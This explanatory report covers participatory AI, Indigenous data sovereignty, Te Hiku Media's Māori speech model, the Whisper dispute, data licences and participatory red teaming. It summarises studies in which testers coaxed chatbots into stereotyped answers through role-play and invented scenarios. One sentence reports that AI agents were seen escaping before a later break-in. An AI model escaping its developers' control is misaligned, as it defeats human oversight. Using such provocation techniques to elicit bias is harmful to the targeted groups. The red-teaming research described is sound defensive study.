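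Sloane and colleagues think people already participate in machine learning far more than they realise. Someone who picks out the photographs in an online security puzzle, or whose phone supplies traffic data to Google Maps, is improving an AI system, usually without pay. They call this "participation as work". Birhane and colleagues would not count unknowing help as participation, but Sloane and colleagues include it to show who is owed something. They want companies to ask for consent, offer an alternative and pay those who agree.

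"Participation as consultation" covers short projects such as workshops. Sloane and colleagues draw a warning from city planning, where some cities began to require workshops before approving a project. Such workshops can become a performance in which experts listen politely and then ignore what residents need. "Participation as justice" means a long partnership in which the people affected help design the system throughout. Sloane and colleagues doubt that this is possible in a company whose business depends on extracting data.

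They attribute the shortage of such partnerships to scale. A technology company wants to take a product that works in one place and sell it in many others at little extra cost, but consulting people properly costs money in each new place. If a firm spends $100,000 working with parents in one city on software that assigns children to schools, doing the same in all 200 cities that buy it would cost $20 million. The firm will be tempted to consult only in the first city and sell the other 199 software shaped by that city's parents.

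Sloane and colleagues describe the temptation well, but they support their account with argument and examples and did not measure how often companies give in to it. Some of the cost would also fall with practice, because parents in the tenth city will raise many of the same problems as parents in the first.

### An old problem and three projects

Birhane and colleagues trace the misuse of participation to well before computing. In the 1920s, British administrators in tropical Africa governed through local chiefs and customary authority. This made colonial rule look like self-government, but the local people who took part were enforcing what the empire wanted. In Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s, researchers used participation for nearly the opposite purpose, to give workers and their unions more control over tasks and new technology.

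Their three case studies differ in a similar way. Masakhane is an online community in which more than 400 people from over 20 countries have worked on language technology for Africa. One project produced 46 machine translation benchmarks, covering translation from English into 39 African languages and from three languages into English. Anyone could join, and participants moved freely between roles and voted on meeting agendas. But a company with more computers could take the resulting data, build a profitable product and become the recognised authority on African languages.

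In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, organised the recording and labelling of 300 hours of spoken Māori in ten days, enough to start building tools such as speech recognition. The community then refused to hand the data to outside companies and insisted that any technology built from it directly benefit Māori. Birhane and colleagues count such refusal as a form of participation.

The Data Card Playbook is a set of templates and group activities for documenting datasets. Its designers wanted a wider range of people to understand what a dataset contains, but they gave participants fixed roles and clear tasks. Participants could improve the description of a collection of face photographs without a chance to ask whether anyone should build a system from it. If a government used that system to target refugees, the better documentation would not help them.

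Masakhane gave its members much control over the process but little over what outsiders did with the result. Te Hiku kept control of both. This difference suggests that a practical test for participation-washing is to ask what participants can still prevent after the workshops end.

Birhane and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate different kinds of participation, so the cases don't show which kind is common. The researchers want participation to grow, and most of them worked at Google or DeepMind, so they aren't hostile outsiders. They also warn that the benefits of participation, such as new skills and a sense of empowerment, are gradual and hard to measure, so a cost-benefit analysis may make it look wasteful. That is plausible, but it also makes supporters' claims about these benefits hard to refute. The measurement problem doesn't apply to the separate claim that participation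 reduces the number of harmful failures, because people can count those.

### A ceiling on participation

Most participatory projects have concerned a system with a known purpose, such as sharing out donated food. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are trained on an enormous amount of data and have no fixed purpose; other people adapt them to many different tasks. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that the lack of a fixed purpose puts a "participatory ceiling" on how far affected communities can shape these models.

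Suresh and colleagues assessed how developers and researchers had tried to involve the public in such models, using a scale that runs from consultation through inclusion and collaboration to ownership. They classed preference training as consultation in every respect, because the developer sets the standards that raters apply. Methods in which the public helps write a model's rules rated somewhat higher, since people can discuss the rules or propose their own. But participants could not decide whether the model was built, what else it was trained on or where it was used. Red teaming counted as inclusion when testers discussed their findings with the developer, though the developer still decided what to do about them.

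One reason inclusion has a limited effect is that developers have little to gain by sharing control. Companies answer to their shareholders, and large technology firms say they are not liable for what individuals do with their products. Campaigners on an advisory board would also be well placed to find things to criticise.

The other reason is that people's knowledge of their own setting may not help with a developer's general questions. A teacher who knows her pupils can say a lot about the risks of putting an AI tutor in her classroom. But if a developer asks her whether it matters more for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions, most of what she knows doesn't help. The number of groups is also a problem. A developer that held just one hour-long meeting with speakers of each of the world's roughly 7,000 languages would need about three and a half years of full working days.

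These reasons call for different remedies. A government could change a company's incentives by making it liable for harm. Suresh and colleagues think the problem of generality would still limit participation even if a university, a government or an open-source community built the model.

Communities can probably do less to shape a model than to withhold something from it. A people can refuse to let a model use their recordings without knowing every future use of the model. Some improvements, such as removing nonsense from a model's Greenlandic, don't depend on a particular use either. The review behind the argument also covers only a selection of methods that existed by early 2024. It shows that developers had shared little power by then, but it doesn't show that they never could.

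### The shared layer

Suresh and colleagues propose moving much of the participation away from the general model, which they call the "foundation". They would add a "subfloor" between the foundation and the "surface", which is a particular application, such as a chatbot that answers one clinic's patients. The subfloor would be a set of shared data, tests, rules and institutions for one field, such as health care. A charity, union, local government or community organisation could own it.

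Their main example is software that listens to a medical appointment, transcribes it and summarises it for the patient's record. Such software must cope with many accents and dialects without getting the medicine wrong or repeating stereotypes. The developer of a general speech model knows too little about any of this, and a single clinic may have too few recordings of some dialects to test it properly. The shared layer would work as follows:

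1. Patient organisations collect speech from their own communities. One in a mostly Black area might record African American Language, with Black midwives helping to decide what to collect.
2. Each organisation names the harms that worry it most. The midwives might choose errors in maternal care, while a group representing Asian-American immigrants might choose errors in mental health care.
3. The organisations pool their recordings and use them to adapt one shared speech model, which they then test for all the harms on the list.
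4. Each hospital decides with its patients and staff whether it wants the software. If it does, it adds checks for its own patients and a way for them to opt out.

Sharing the testing would save a lot of work. If 40 clinics each tested the software on ten dialects, they would run 400 tests. If a shared body tested the ten dialects and each clinic ran one local check, the total would be 50. This arrangement would also put the question of which mistakes are dangerous to people who can answer it, such as midwives in the case of maternity records.

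A subfloor could also put pressure on the developer. In another example, a journalists' union gathers its members' and publishers' claims over their articles and bargains for payment, which a single writer could hardly do. This part of the proposal is closest to Indigenous data sovereignty. A people's own institution could run a subfloor for its language, although if it joined a national health body, it would again be only one of many participants.

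The examples are hypothetical, though Suresh and colleagues discussed each with someone who knows the field. They admit that a subfloor covering something as large as the English language could become another distant central authority, and that powerful companies could use the arrangement for participation-washing. The arrangement also relies on unpaid or badly paid work from people who already have too much to do. It could also be unclear which layer is responsible for a mistake. If the shared speech model mistranscribed a drug's name because of a flaw in the general model, the hospital, the patient organisations and the developer could all blame each other.

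A subfloor would not have helped Hugging Face either. The model that did most of the damage was for internal research and had no patients, journalists or other users to organise around. The two groups of sceptics largely agree that community participation, at least as it exists now, has little to offer on failures of that kind.

### Who takes part

Kim and colleagues also studied how 37 AI projects found their participants. They sorted the people involved into overlapping groups:

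| Group | Projects |
|---|---|
| People who would use the system to make decisions | 24 |
| People who supplied or labelled data | 23 |
| People about whom the system would make decisions | 14 |

In health care, for example, a nurse who consults a risk score belongs to the first group and the patient it describes belongs to the third. One of the projects left patients out of the design of a tool for health workers, partly because patients were harder to involve. The people who live with a system's decisions were therefore the least likely of these groups to take part, though the argument from knowledge relies mostly on them.

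Researchers started the recruitment in 24 of the projects and participants in only five. The most common method, used in 22 projects, was to recruit through an organisation such as a charity or university. This is often sensible, since people may trust a local charity more than a stranger from a university, but it favours those whom an organisation already knows. All five interviewees also relied heavily on personal contacts. One said that when approaching a community, "you're always working in the wake" of what the university had done there before.

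Seventeen of the projects were in the United States. Kim and colleagues included one project that built a tool for analysing Māori text, but they did not count Indigenous participants separately. They picked the projects to cover a variety of methods, so the proportions may not hold for participatory AI in general. Their interviewees came from their own professional networks.

They did, however, judge that ten projects gave some participants a degree of ownership, the highest level on the scale that Suresh and colleagues used. These included work on African-language translation and a tool that helped gig workers investigate their pay. None of the ten involved building a general-purpose chatbot, which fits the idea of a ceiling.

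Even a well-run project may not last. Three of the five interviewees said that charities were no longer using the algorithms researchers had built for them, usually because the researchers had moved on or the charity had changed how it collected data. Some partners had still gained funding, better records or more standing with government, so the projects weren't necessarily failures. But people who joined to change how an AI system treated them probably didn't get that change.

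### Where the views disagree about facts

Some of the dispute over inclusion is about rights, and no experiment will settle it. The rest turns on four questions of fact.

The first question is whether communities can control their data. The case for Indigenous authority over AI depends on communities being able to refuse the use of their data in practice, even after someone has copied a recording or trained a model on it. Critics of participation-washing suspect that companies will get most of the benefit, as they might from Masakhane's translations.

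Advocates of wider participation expect affected people to detect harms that others miss, but the engineering sceptics expect them to add little to detecting harms from weapons or loss of control.

It is also unclear how much outside input changes a model. Developers have trained models on the judgements of particular groups and on principles written with the public, so researchers can measure whether those models behave differently. Those who want Indigenous knowledge to change how people think about AI are asking for more than a change in behaviour, because a chatbot could become more polite about Māori customs without being designed any differently.

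The last question is whether participation changes decisions, especially the decision to release a model. Interviews inside AI companies are relevant here, and sceptics of both kinds would expect them to show few cases where a community stopped or delayed anything. A developer can know about a problem and still carry on. OpenAI staff saw agents escaping in May, and the break-in still happened in July.

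## Whether communities can control their data and language models

A community can keep its data to itself or share copies with conditions attached. Keeping the data means paying for computers and for people to run them. Conditions cost less, but they work only on people who read them and have a reason to follow them. Most of the tools that communities have developed so far are conditions.

### Agreements and labels

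A data agreement is a contract between a community and an institution that holds or wants its data. Under the OCAP principles of First Nations in Canada, a contract might name the permitted research, forbid copies to anyone else and set a date for returning the data. The CARE principles are looser, so a community that relies on them has to write such terms itself. If a university breaks the agreement by sending the data to an AI company, the community can sue the university but usually has no contract claim against the company, because the company didn't sign the agreement.

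Agreements probably work best between organisations that expect to keep dealing with each other. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster, has one with RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, and Ngā Taonga Sound & Vision, an archive that looks after the world's largest collection of historical recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language. The three are developing software to transcribe Māori and New Zealand English, and according to RNZ, their agreement limits the reuse of recordings. A partner that broke it would struggle to get the others' help again.

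Traditional Knowledge labels are for material that has already left a community, such as songs in a museum's collection. Local Contexts, a non-profit, provides a standard set. A community adapts the wording, and the museum shows the label beside the item in its catalogue. Communities use one label to request credit, and others to explain that only women should hear a song or that people should tell a story only in a certain season.

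The museum has to agree to show the label, and users have to respect it. A label is not a licence, so someone who ignores it faces no penalty. Labels are also written for human readers. A program that gathers web pages for training may copy a recording without its label, or copy both and treat the label as ordinary text. A developer could easily write a filter that skips labelled items, but doing so would be voluntary.

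### Licences

A licence has more legal force than a label because it permits copying that copyright law would otherwise forbid. Someone who breaks the terms loses that permission, and the owner can sue.

Te Hiku Media's kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, licence has more than one version. The version for its programming tools, *papareo api*, keeps guardianship of the tools with Te Hiku, and a companion version makes Te Hiku the guardian of any recordings people contribute. Both versions state that Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from public goods as others do. Would-be users must ask permission, and Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) gives priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them.

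Te Hiku calls this a "living license" and expects to revise it. That suits a long relationship, but a judge would need to know which terms applied on the day of a breach. No court seems to have ruled on the licence yet. Karaitiana Taiuru, the Māori data expert who objected to treating kaitiakitanga and hózhó as equivalents, wanted to go further and proposed five new licences based on Te Hiku's in *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences* (2021). Taiuru also complained there that discussions of Māori data had ignored traditional Māori models of property.

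African researchers, by contrast, have given away too much data. Most release language data under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a work on simple conditions, or under CC0, which waives all the owner's rights. Speakers on a June 2025 panel discussed how CC0 may help outsiders extract African language data, according to Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* (2025).

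The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which African legal scholars launched in 2024, requires more of users in richer countries. Tarkowski's *NOODL* (2026) explains that all users must credit the contributors and share any new version on the same terms. Users in countries that the World Bank classes as high-income must also provide a benefit before using the data. The data provider specifies the benefit, which could be money, access to computers or training for local researchers. Users elsewhere do not have to provide a benefit, but CIPIT's *NOODL*, a page by a Kenyan law centre that helped draft the licence, adds that they must keep the data within developing countries.

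The World Bank does not class China as high-income, so under NOODL a large Chinese AI company could use the data on the same terms as a student in Kisumu. Lelapa AI, an African research lab, avoided this problem in its Esethu licence by distinguishing Africa from everywhere else. NOODL also has no general ban on commercial use. Tarkowski worries most about enforcement. A community would have to find out that a company had trained on its recordings and then, most likely, sue it abroad.

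By April 2026 NOODL covered only one dataset, a collection of Dholuo speech. About five million people speak Dholuo, mostly in Kenya, where the Luo are not usually counted among the peoples who claim Indigenous status. People who helped create the data chose the licence after a series of workshops. Chijioke Okorie, one of NOODL's designers, had found that many researchers used open licences without fully understanding them.

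Two reviews support her. *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets* (Gordon and Madekufamba) examined 249 African language projects and found that most datasets lacked clear copyright and licensing information. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) found that people rarely apply the rules on combining Creative Commons licences. For instance, material whose licence requires new versions to keep the same terms can't be published in a single dataset with material whose licence forbids commercial use. If researchers who support these communities misread their licences, a company that scrapes millions of web pages is unlikely to read them more accurately.

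All such licences depend on the law requiring permission. American law allows some copying without permission as fair use, and if a court decides that training on a recording qualifies, the developer can ignore the licence's conditions. Copyright also protects only particular recordings or texts, so nobody holds copyright in the Māori language.

### Keeping data and models at home

A community that stores its own data doesn't have to rely on a company to respect a licence. It can also download a publicly released general-purpose model, run it on its own machines and adapt it with local data without sending that data to the developer. A breach would then require a break-in or a leak by an insider, which are ordinary security problems.

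The Indigenous Pathfinders in AI programme at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, gives Indigenous participants seven weeks of machine learning training. In July 2026, participants presented prototypes meant to run within the communities they serve, according to BetaKit. SAI Cheese, an app for preventive dental care, stores health data locally, and Portage helps teachers use cultural knowledge in schools. Because these are prototypes from a short course, they show that local hosting is feasible but not that a community can maintain it for ten years.

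Paying to run a model can be the hard part of controlling it. Te Taka Keegan, who favoured adapting general models, has helped create a synthetic Māori voice from less than eight hours of speech by one speaker, surnamed Katipa. *Māori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026) reports that Keegan did not release the model publicly and is discussing its future with Katipa's three iwi (tribes). "Guardianship of this needs to sit with them," he said, rather than with his university. Withholding the model also makes it harder for strangers to fake her speech. A Wellington company donated the hosting and computing power, but only for a year.

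### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media has gone furthest in controlling both a language model and the data behind it. It is a radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, and is accountable to five iwi. It began archiving its broadcasts in 1990 and built a large collection of interviews with elders who had grown up speaking Māori. Few people could search thousands of hours of recordings by ear, so the station wanted software to transcribe them.

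Speech recognition software needs audio matched with the right text. More than 2,500 people signed up for Te Hiku's ten-day recording drive in 2018 and read over 200,000 phrases aloud, according to Lee's post on Nvidia's blog, *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. They produced 300 hours of audio, or about seven minutes for each person who signed up. Te Hiku later turned away companies that had offered to buy recordings, according to *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026).

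Te Hiku trained its first model on nearly 400 hours of labelled speech. By 2024 it was using about 5,000 hours, including some English, according to *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024). One person transcribed each archive recording, and a senior language expert checked the transcript.

The usual measure of such a model is the word error rate,

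WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of words it gets wrong, D the number it leaves out, I the number it adds and N the number of words in the correct text. Te Hiku's rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent.

The language experts can reject a new version of the model even if its error rate is lower. People in the north often pronounce the Māori "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", though they spell it the standard way. One new version had a lower error rate overall but began to split such words, turning *whakamua* (forward) into *haka mua*, which is gibberish, so the experts held it back. The engineers suspected that 930 extra hours of English had trained the model to transcribe the "h" sound as "h", so they added about 90 hours of regional Māori and over 500 hours of artificial speech that switches between the languages. This fixed the problem and lowered the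 error rate further.

Te Hiku's staff could hear that the earlier version worked poorly for the people it was meant to serve, and they had the authority to stop its release. They did so even though its average score had improved. An outside developer would probably have released it because of that improvement.

This independence relied on public money. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform* reported in 2019 that the New Zealand government would invest NZ$13 million in Papa Reo, Te Hiku's platform for language tools. The funding runs for seven years from 2020, so it should end around 2027. Papa Reo is also meant to let smaller Indigenous communities build their own tools while keeping their data, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*.

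### The dispute over Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. About 1,381 of those hours were labelled as Māori, more than three times what Te Hiku had started with. Te Hiku's team objected in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). The team's main questions, quoted in Willison (2023), were where OpenAI got its Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build something from the data and release the result.

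Indigenous experts interviewed for *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) accepted that tools such as Whisper can help to revive languages, but feared that gathering data without consent would lead to abuse and distort their cultures. OpenAI's defenders could say that the audio was public and that anyone, including Māori, can use Whisper free of charge. However, free access most benefits companies that can turn a model into a product.

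On Hugging Face, which hosts copies of Whisper, mmitchell proposed in *Māori language governance & removal* that the people responsible work with Māori on how to use the disputed data, then retrain the model without it. A user without access to the training data pointed out that only OpenAI could retrain the model, and suggested suppressing Māori output instead. Whisper first predicts a tag for the audio's language, and anyone running it can set the log probability of the Māori tag to minus infinity. This makes the tag's probability zero, so Whisper never selects Māori as the transcription language.

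This hides the model's Māori without removing anything it learned, and works only on copies whose users make the change. It also didn't address the complaint. Keoni Mahelona of Te Hiku replied that his team wanted to know what the data was, where it came from and how OpenAI got it, rather than to have the data itself. Because OpenAI kept the dataset private, outsiders can't check how much of the 1,381 hours was really Māori or whether any came from Te Hiku's broadcasts.

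### How the models compare

Te Hiku's model gets about 92 per cent of words right in Māori and 82 per cent in speech that mixes Māori and English. These figures date from 2024, and the press was still citing them in May 2026. RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024) calls Te Hiku's tools the best in the world. The table compares the model's error rate with ElevenLabs' figures for general models, one of which ElevenLabs sells.

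| Model | Date of figure | Test | Word error rate in Māori |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku | 2024 | Te Hiku's own | 10% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v1 | 2025 | FLEURS | 15.6% |
| OpenAI Whisper large-v3 | 2025 | FLEURS | 36.5% |
| Google Gemini Flash 2 | 2025 | FLEURS | 42.3% |

The 10 per cent figure can't be compared directly with the others because they come from different tests. FLEURS is a public test in which people read out sentences translated from English Wikipedia. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues assessed its Māori portion as they would a student's work. It had only four speakers, two of whom had poor pronunciation. A translator had used *taumaha*, a word for physical or emotional weight, to describe heavy traffic. Some speakers misread their sentences, so a model that accurately transcribed what they said would lose marks.

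Te Hiku's own test, Te Taumata, has 37 speakers, recorded mostly in interviews and conversation. Four were born before 1930 and learned Māori with little influence from English. As Te Hiku's model improved on these older speakers, it got worse on FLEURS. The team accepted this because it wants to restore the way those elders speak.

Duncan and colleagues have also run Whisper and a model from Meta on Te Taumata, which is the fairer comparison. But they keep the test private to protect the community's control over its language, so nobody else can repeat the result, and they admit that it favours the speech of the far north. Te Hiku's model has 120 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) against Whisper's 1,550 million. It is probably better at the Māori its community speaks, but how much better is uncertain, and the general models in the table are no longer new. Results for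 Irish give some support to small specialist models. A group in Dublin reached a word error rate of 10.9 per cent in 2025, while Whisper has scored over 100 per cent, which can happen when a model adds many words that nobody said.

### Newer projects

First Languages AI Reality, a Mila project co-founded by the Northern Cheyenne engineer Michael Running Wolf, aims to build speech recognition for Indigenous languages in North America. Many of these languages are polysynthetic, so a single long word can express what takes a sentence in English. Most words therefore appear rarely or never in a model's training data, and a few hundred hours of speech may be less effective than they were for Māori. In their September 2026 United Nations article, Miole and Park described the project as seeking to build voice AI around data sovereignty, but gave no measure of accuracy.

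The same article praises Mozilla's Common Voice, a project in which volunteers record and check speech, for its work with speakers of Taiwan's Indigenous Formosan languages. These volunteers help shape the technology by creating the data. However, Common Voice has traditionally released recordings under CC0, and communities can't later attach conditions to recordings released this way. Mozilla has since supported NOODL and a new platform, the Mozilla Data Collective, where communities can share data and keep ownership of it.

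Masakhane, the network of African language researchers, chose early to work openly and has produced a great deal that way. But Carnegie Endowment (2024), which studied Masakhane and two similar projects in Ghana and Kenya, found that African language communities have distinct and often conflicting interests. Researchers with little data also face the same temptation to scrape websites as large companies do. Masakhane became involved in a copyright dispute after its members trained translation models on JW300, a collection of texts from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, although the site's terms did not allow it.

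IKTRACE instead aims to find out how academic papers represent Indigenous knowledge. Azin and colleagues, at Carleton University in Ottawa, worked with the Kitikmeot Heritage Society and other Inuit partners, who wanted control over how others write about their knowledge and language. Together they developed a list of nine subjects, such as food, governance and land. The researchers then used software to pick out relevant names and passages from 417 public documents on the Canadian Arctic, about 31,000 pages.

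An expert who works closely with Indigenous partners checked a fifth of the names and places that one program had marked, and accepted 94.87 per cent. Finding passages by meaning was harder, and three researchers who reviewed 105 of these passages judged that the software had put 65 per cent in the right category. Another program, which used a large language model, sometimes invented or misattributed relationships. Community members had not yet validated any of the results, but the team plans this validation as its next step.

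The project shows how hard it is to keep control of data, even with good intentions. At least one of its tools was a commercial cloud service, so the text passed through a company's computers. The text was already public, which limits the harm. But the researchers also put their datasets on a public website, where they could serve as a well-organised guide to where Indigenous knowledge appears in print. A company collecting training data could find that guide as useful as an Inuit organisation would when checking what others have written.

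### What a community cannot take back

Deleting an original text does not remove copies that others have already scraped. A community can ask the holders it can find to delete their copies. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which documents a family of Indigenous languages in North America, demanded that AI repositories delete data improperly taken from it. Azin and colleagues report the demand but not the outcome.

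Removing material from a trained model is harder still. Training spreads what a model learns across all its parameters, so no single parameter holds the Māori-language material. The only sure method is to retrain the model from scratch without the unwanted material. Māori made up about 0.2 per cent of Whisper's training audio, so to be sure of removing it, OpenAI would have to retrain the model on the other 99.8 per cent.

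Researchers have tried cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning. A common one is to train the model a little more to make it worse at reproducing the unwanted text. The model may then stop producing the text when asked directly, but several teams have recovered supposedly forgotten material by rewording the question, briefly training the model on something related, or storing the model's numbers less precisely. Unlearning can also damage abilities the developer wanted to keep, such as using a related language.

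Even perfect unlearning would apply only to copies that the developer controls. OpenAI released Whisper for anyone to download, so people would still have the old version even if OpenAI published a new one without Māori.

### The price of refusal

A community that refuses to share its data may get worse service from the AI products its members still use. A model that gets 36.5 per cent of words wrong when transcribing a 1,000-word interview would leave 365 mistakes to correct, compared with 100 at Te Hiku's error rate. A chatbot's safeguards may also be weaker in some languages.

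Te Hiku avoided most of this drawback by building something better, but smaller peoples may not be able to do the same. About 190,000 people can hold a conversation in Māori, so the NZ$13 million budget comes to around NZ$68 per speaker. For a language with 2,000 speakers, it would come to NZ$6,500 per speaker. Keegan's voice model suggests that some tools now need far less data, and Te Hiku's platform may let other communities share the expense.

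Giving companies data doesn't guarantee that their speech recognition will work well in a community's language. OpenAI trained Whisper on over a thousand hours of audio labelled as Māori, yet a later version still got more than a third of words wrong on the FLEURS test. OpenAI had little commercial reason to check its recordings as carefully as Te Hiku's experts checked theirs. ElevenLabs did much better on the same test, which suggests that companies can sometimes improve without Te Hiku's help. That weakens Te Hiku's bargaining position, because a company that can get enough Māori data elsewhere doesn't need to accept its terms.

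Refusing to share data therefore gives a community the most leverage when very little of its language is online, which is also when language technology serves its members worst. Whether to use that leverage depends on what the community wants. A community that mainly wants its grandparents to be able to dictate messages might reasonably license a few hundred hours of everyday speech to a company and withhold ceremonial recordings. Another might prefer having no product to having one that teaches children a foreign accent.

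### What gives control

The best evidence is for communities keeping possession of their data. Te Hiku kept its archive, turned down buyers and stopped a flawed version of its own model, all without having to win a lawsuit. But Te Hiku is only one organisation, and an unusually well-funded one, and its control did not extend to the Māori language as a whole, as OpenAI's Whisper model showed.

Contracts rest on settled law and can bind a named partner, but they do little to restrain anyone who has not signed them. Licences are less proven. The kaitiakitanga licence appears to work largely because Te Hiku also holds the data and decides who gets it, and it has yet to be shown that a company in a rich country will pay under NOODL. Labels, and licences on material that anyone can already download, are mostly requests. They can still guide developers who want to behave well, and developers who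 ignore them cannot claim they were not told.

A community whose recordings are still only on tape has more choices than one whose archive is already online, because it can still digitise the recordings, store them on its own server and decide whether to share each one.

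## Whether affected people find harms that others miss

Members of a community can test a chatbot without handing over any recordings. They can talk to the finished product, look for answers that would hurt people like them, and report them to the developer. If the argument from knowledge is right, they will find failures that the developer's own testers miss.

Most of the measurements so far concern ratings, which are weaker evidence for this prediction than newly found failures. Suppose deaf and hearing people test the same chatbot. If the deaf testers rate a joke about deafness as more offensive than the hearing testers do, that helps the developer decide what to fix first, but it doesn't add a failure to the developer's list. The deaf testers add one when they object to an answer that the hearing testers passed as harmless, or when they expose a failure by asking a question that no hearing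 tester would have thought of.

### How participatory red teaming works

Participatory red teaming brings in people from outside the usual expert teams, often members of a group that a system may harm. The usual testers have similar backgrounds. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people in eight countries who make or reuse collections of test prompts. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. Nineteen worked with single prompts and answers, so their tests would miss a prejudice that appears only after several exchanges. Few worked in industry, and companies may test differently in private.

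Two projects show how participatory red-teaming works. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 people in South Korea for *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. (This is a different team from the Kim and colleagues who studied recruitment.) Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger project, *STAR*, at Google and Google DeepMind.

**Recruitment and screening.** Kim and colleagues advertised on online platforms for students and professionals and warned that the content might be offensive. Of the 117 people who expressed interest, they excluded seven who reported symptoms of trauma, such as disturbed sleep, and told those seven about counselling. Screening protects people, but it also excludes some of the people most affected by the harm.

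Participants had a 20-minute introduction to AI bias, red teaming and record-keeping. They could also use prompt templates, with examples from unrelated subjects to avoid steering participants.

The Korean participants then spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot produce prejudiced answers. STAR gave its testers more detailed instructions, which a program assembled at random. The instructions specified which rule the model should break, how hard to push, what kind of use to imitate and sometimes which group to target. This led the testers to try for many possible failures, when they might otherwise have concentrated on the easy ones.

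The instructions also shaped what the testers found. Weidinger and colleagues sorted conversations from several sources by theme. About 25 per cent of STAR's conversations concerned gender and race bias, mostly about women, compared with 2 per cent of those that ordinary users had flagged because a model misbehaved. The users complained mostly about advice, computer code and refusals. A community that supplies testers but doesn't help write the instructions therefore has limited influence over what they find.

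The Korean participants scored their own attempts. In STAR, two other people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and gave reasons. If the conversation targeted a particular group, these raters normally belonged to it. When their scores differed by two or more points, a third rater read both sets of reasons and gave another score. The researchers kept all three scores, whereas a majority vote would have discarded the minority's reasons.

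To fix a failure, a developer needs the full conversation, the model version and an explanation of the harm. Kim and colleagues do not report passing their findings to the companies whose chatbots they tested, so their study can't show that anyone fixed the failures. Weidinger and colleagues tested a proprietary model from inside a large AI company, which probably made it easier to pass on their findings.

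Handing findings over to developers would raise a special problem for Indigenous peoples. An elder who found that a chatbot was revealing a restricted story would have to tell the developer what was wrong with the answer, which might confirm that the story was genuine. A people's own institution could keep the transcripts and report only the type of failure, but the developer would then find the failure harder to fix.

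As aftercare, Kim and colleagues offered participants a breathing exercise, a rest, a debriefing and a week's access to free counselling. Participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay.

### Twenty graduates of regional universities

The Korean participants were students and graduates of universities outside the Seoul area, which are known by the derogatory term *jibangdae*. Many Koreans assume these graduates are less able than graduates of prestigious universities in Seoul, and the prejudice affects hiring, friendships and marriage. Kim and colleagues chose to study this prejudice partly because it looks like a fair judgement of merit, so outsiders may overlook it. The participants are not an Indigenous people, and the stereotype concerns education, not ancestry.

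Each participant took part for 120 to 150 minutes and received $38, or roughly $15 to $19 an hour. Sixteen tested ChatGPT, and one of them also tested Gemini. The others tested Gemini, Copilot or Perplexity.

They made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. They generally asked the chatbot to play a part, described an invented situation or stated a prejudice as if it were true. Many drew on their own lives. One private tutor, for example, based a scene on having heard that parents in some districts wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. An average attempt took nearly seven exchanges, whereas most of the testers interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues relied on a single prompt.

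Some answers treated discrimination against regional graduates as a fact of life and advised the graduates to overcome it by their own efforts. Participants consistently judged these answers harmful, which is the best sign that they had special insight. A tester who had never faced the prejudice might have passed the answers as realistic and kind. That judgment would not have been clearly wrong, since a graduate looking for work may need realistic advice. Participants struggled with similar cases themselves, and many classed answers based on statistics as safe even though they found them painful.

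Kim and colleagues had no comparison group of outsiders, so their study cannot show that insiders find more. Graduates of Seoul universities might have done just as well. They might even have done better at some tasks, because they hear what people say about regional graduates when none are in the room. One participant said that people who hadn't experienced the stereotype "can't ask deeper questions", but nobody tested this. Participants also judged their own attempts, so a high success rate could mean that they were good at provoking prejudice or that they had a low threshold for calling an answer prejudiced.

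In a fair test, researchers would give regional graduates, Seoul graduates and professional red teamers the same hours and pay. Members of all three groups would then score the transcripts without knowing who produced them, and the researchers would count the failures that only one group found. Kim and colleagues call for direct comparisons of insiders and outsiders.

### The psychological cost

Participants filled in psychological scales before and after the task. The table gives the size of each significant change as Cohen's d, which here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

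| Measure | Change | Cohen's d | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Stigma consciousness | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Collective self-esteem | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No clear change | – | 0.241 |
| Positive feelings | No clear change | – | 0.708 |

Stigma consciousness is the expectation that others will judge you by your group. Collective self-esteem covers how people regard their group and their place in it, and how they think others regard the group. Participants therefore ended up with a lower opinion of their group's standing, but not of themselves.

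The fall in collective self-esteem is the least certain of these results. Kim and colleagues made ten before-and-after comparisons, counting the parts of the self-esteem scale. If nothing had changed and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. The rise in distress is much too large to explain this way.

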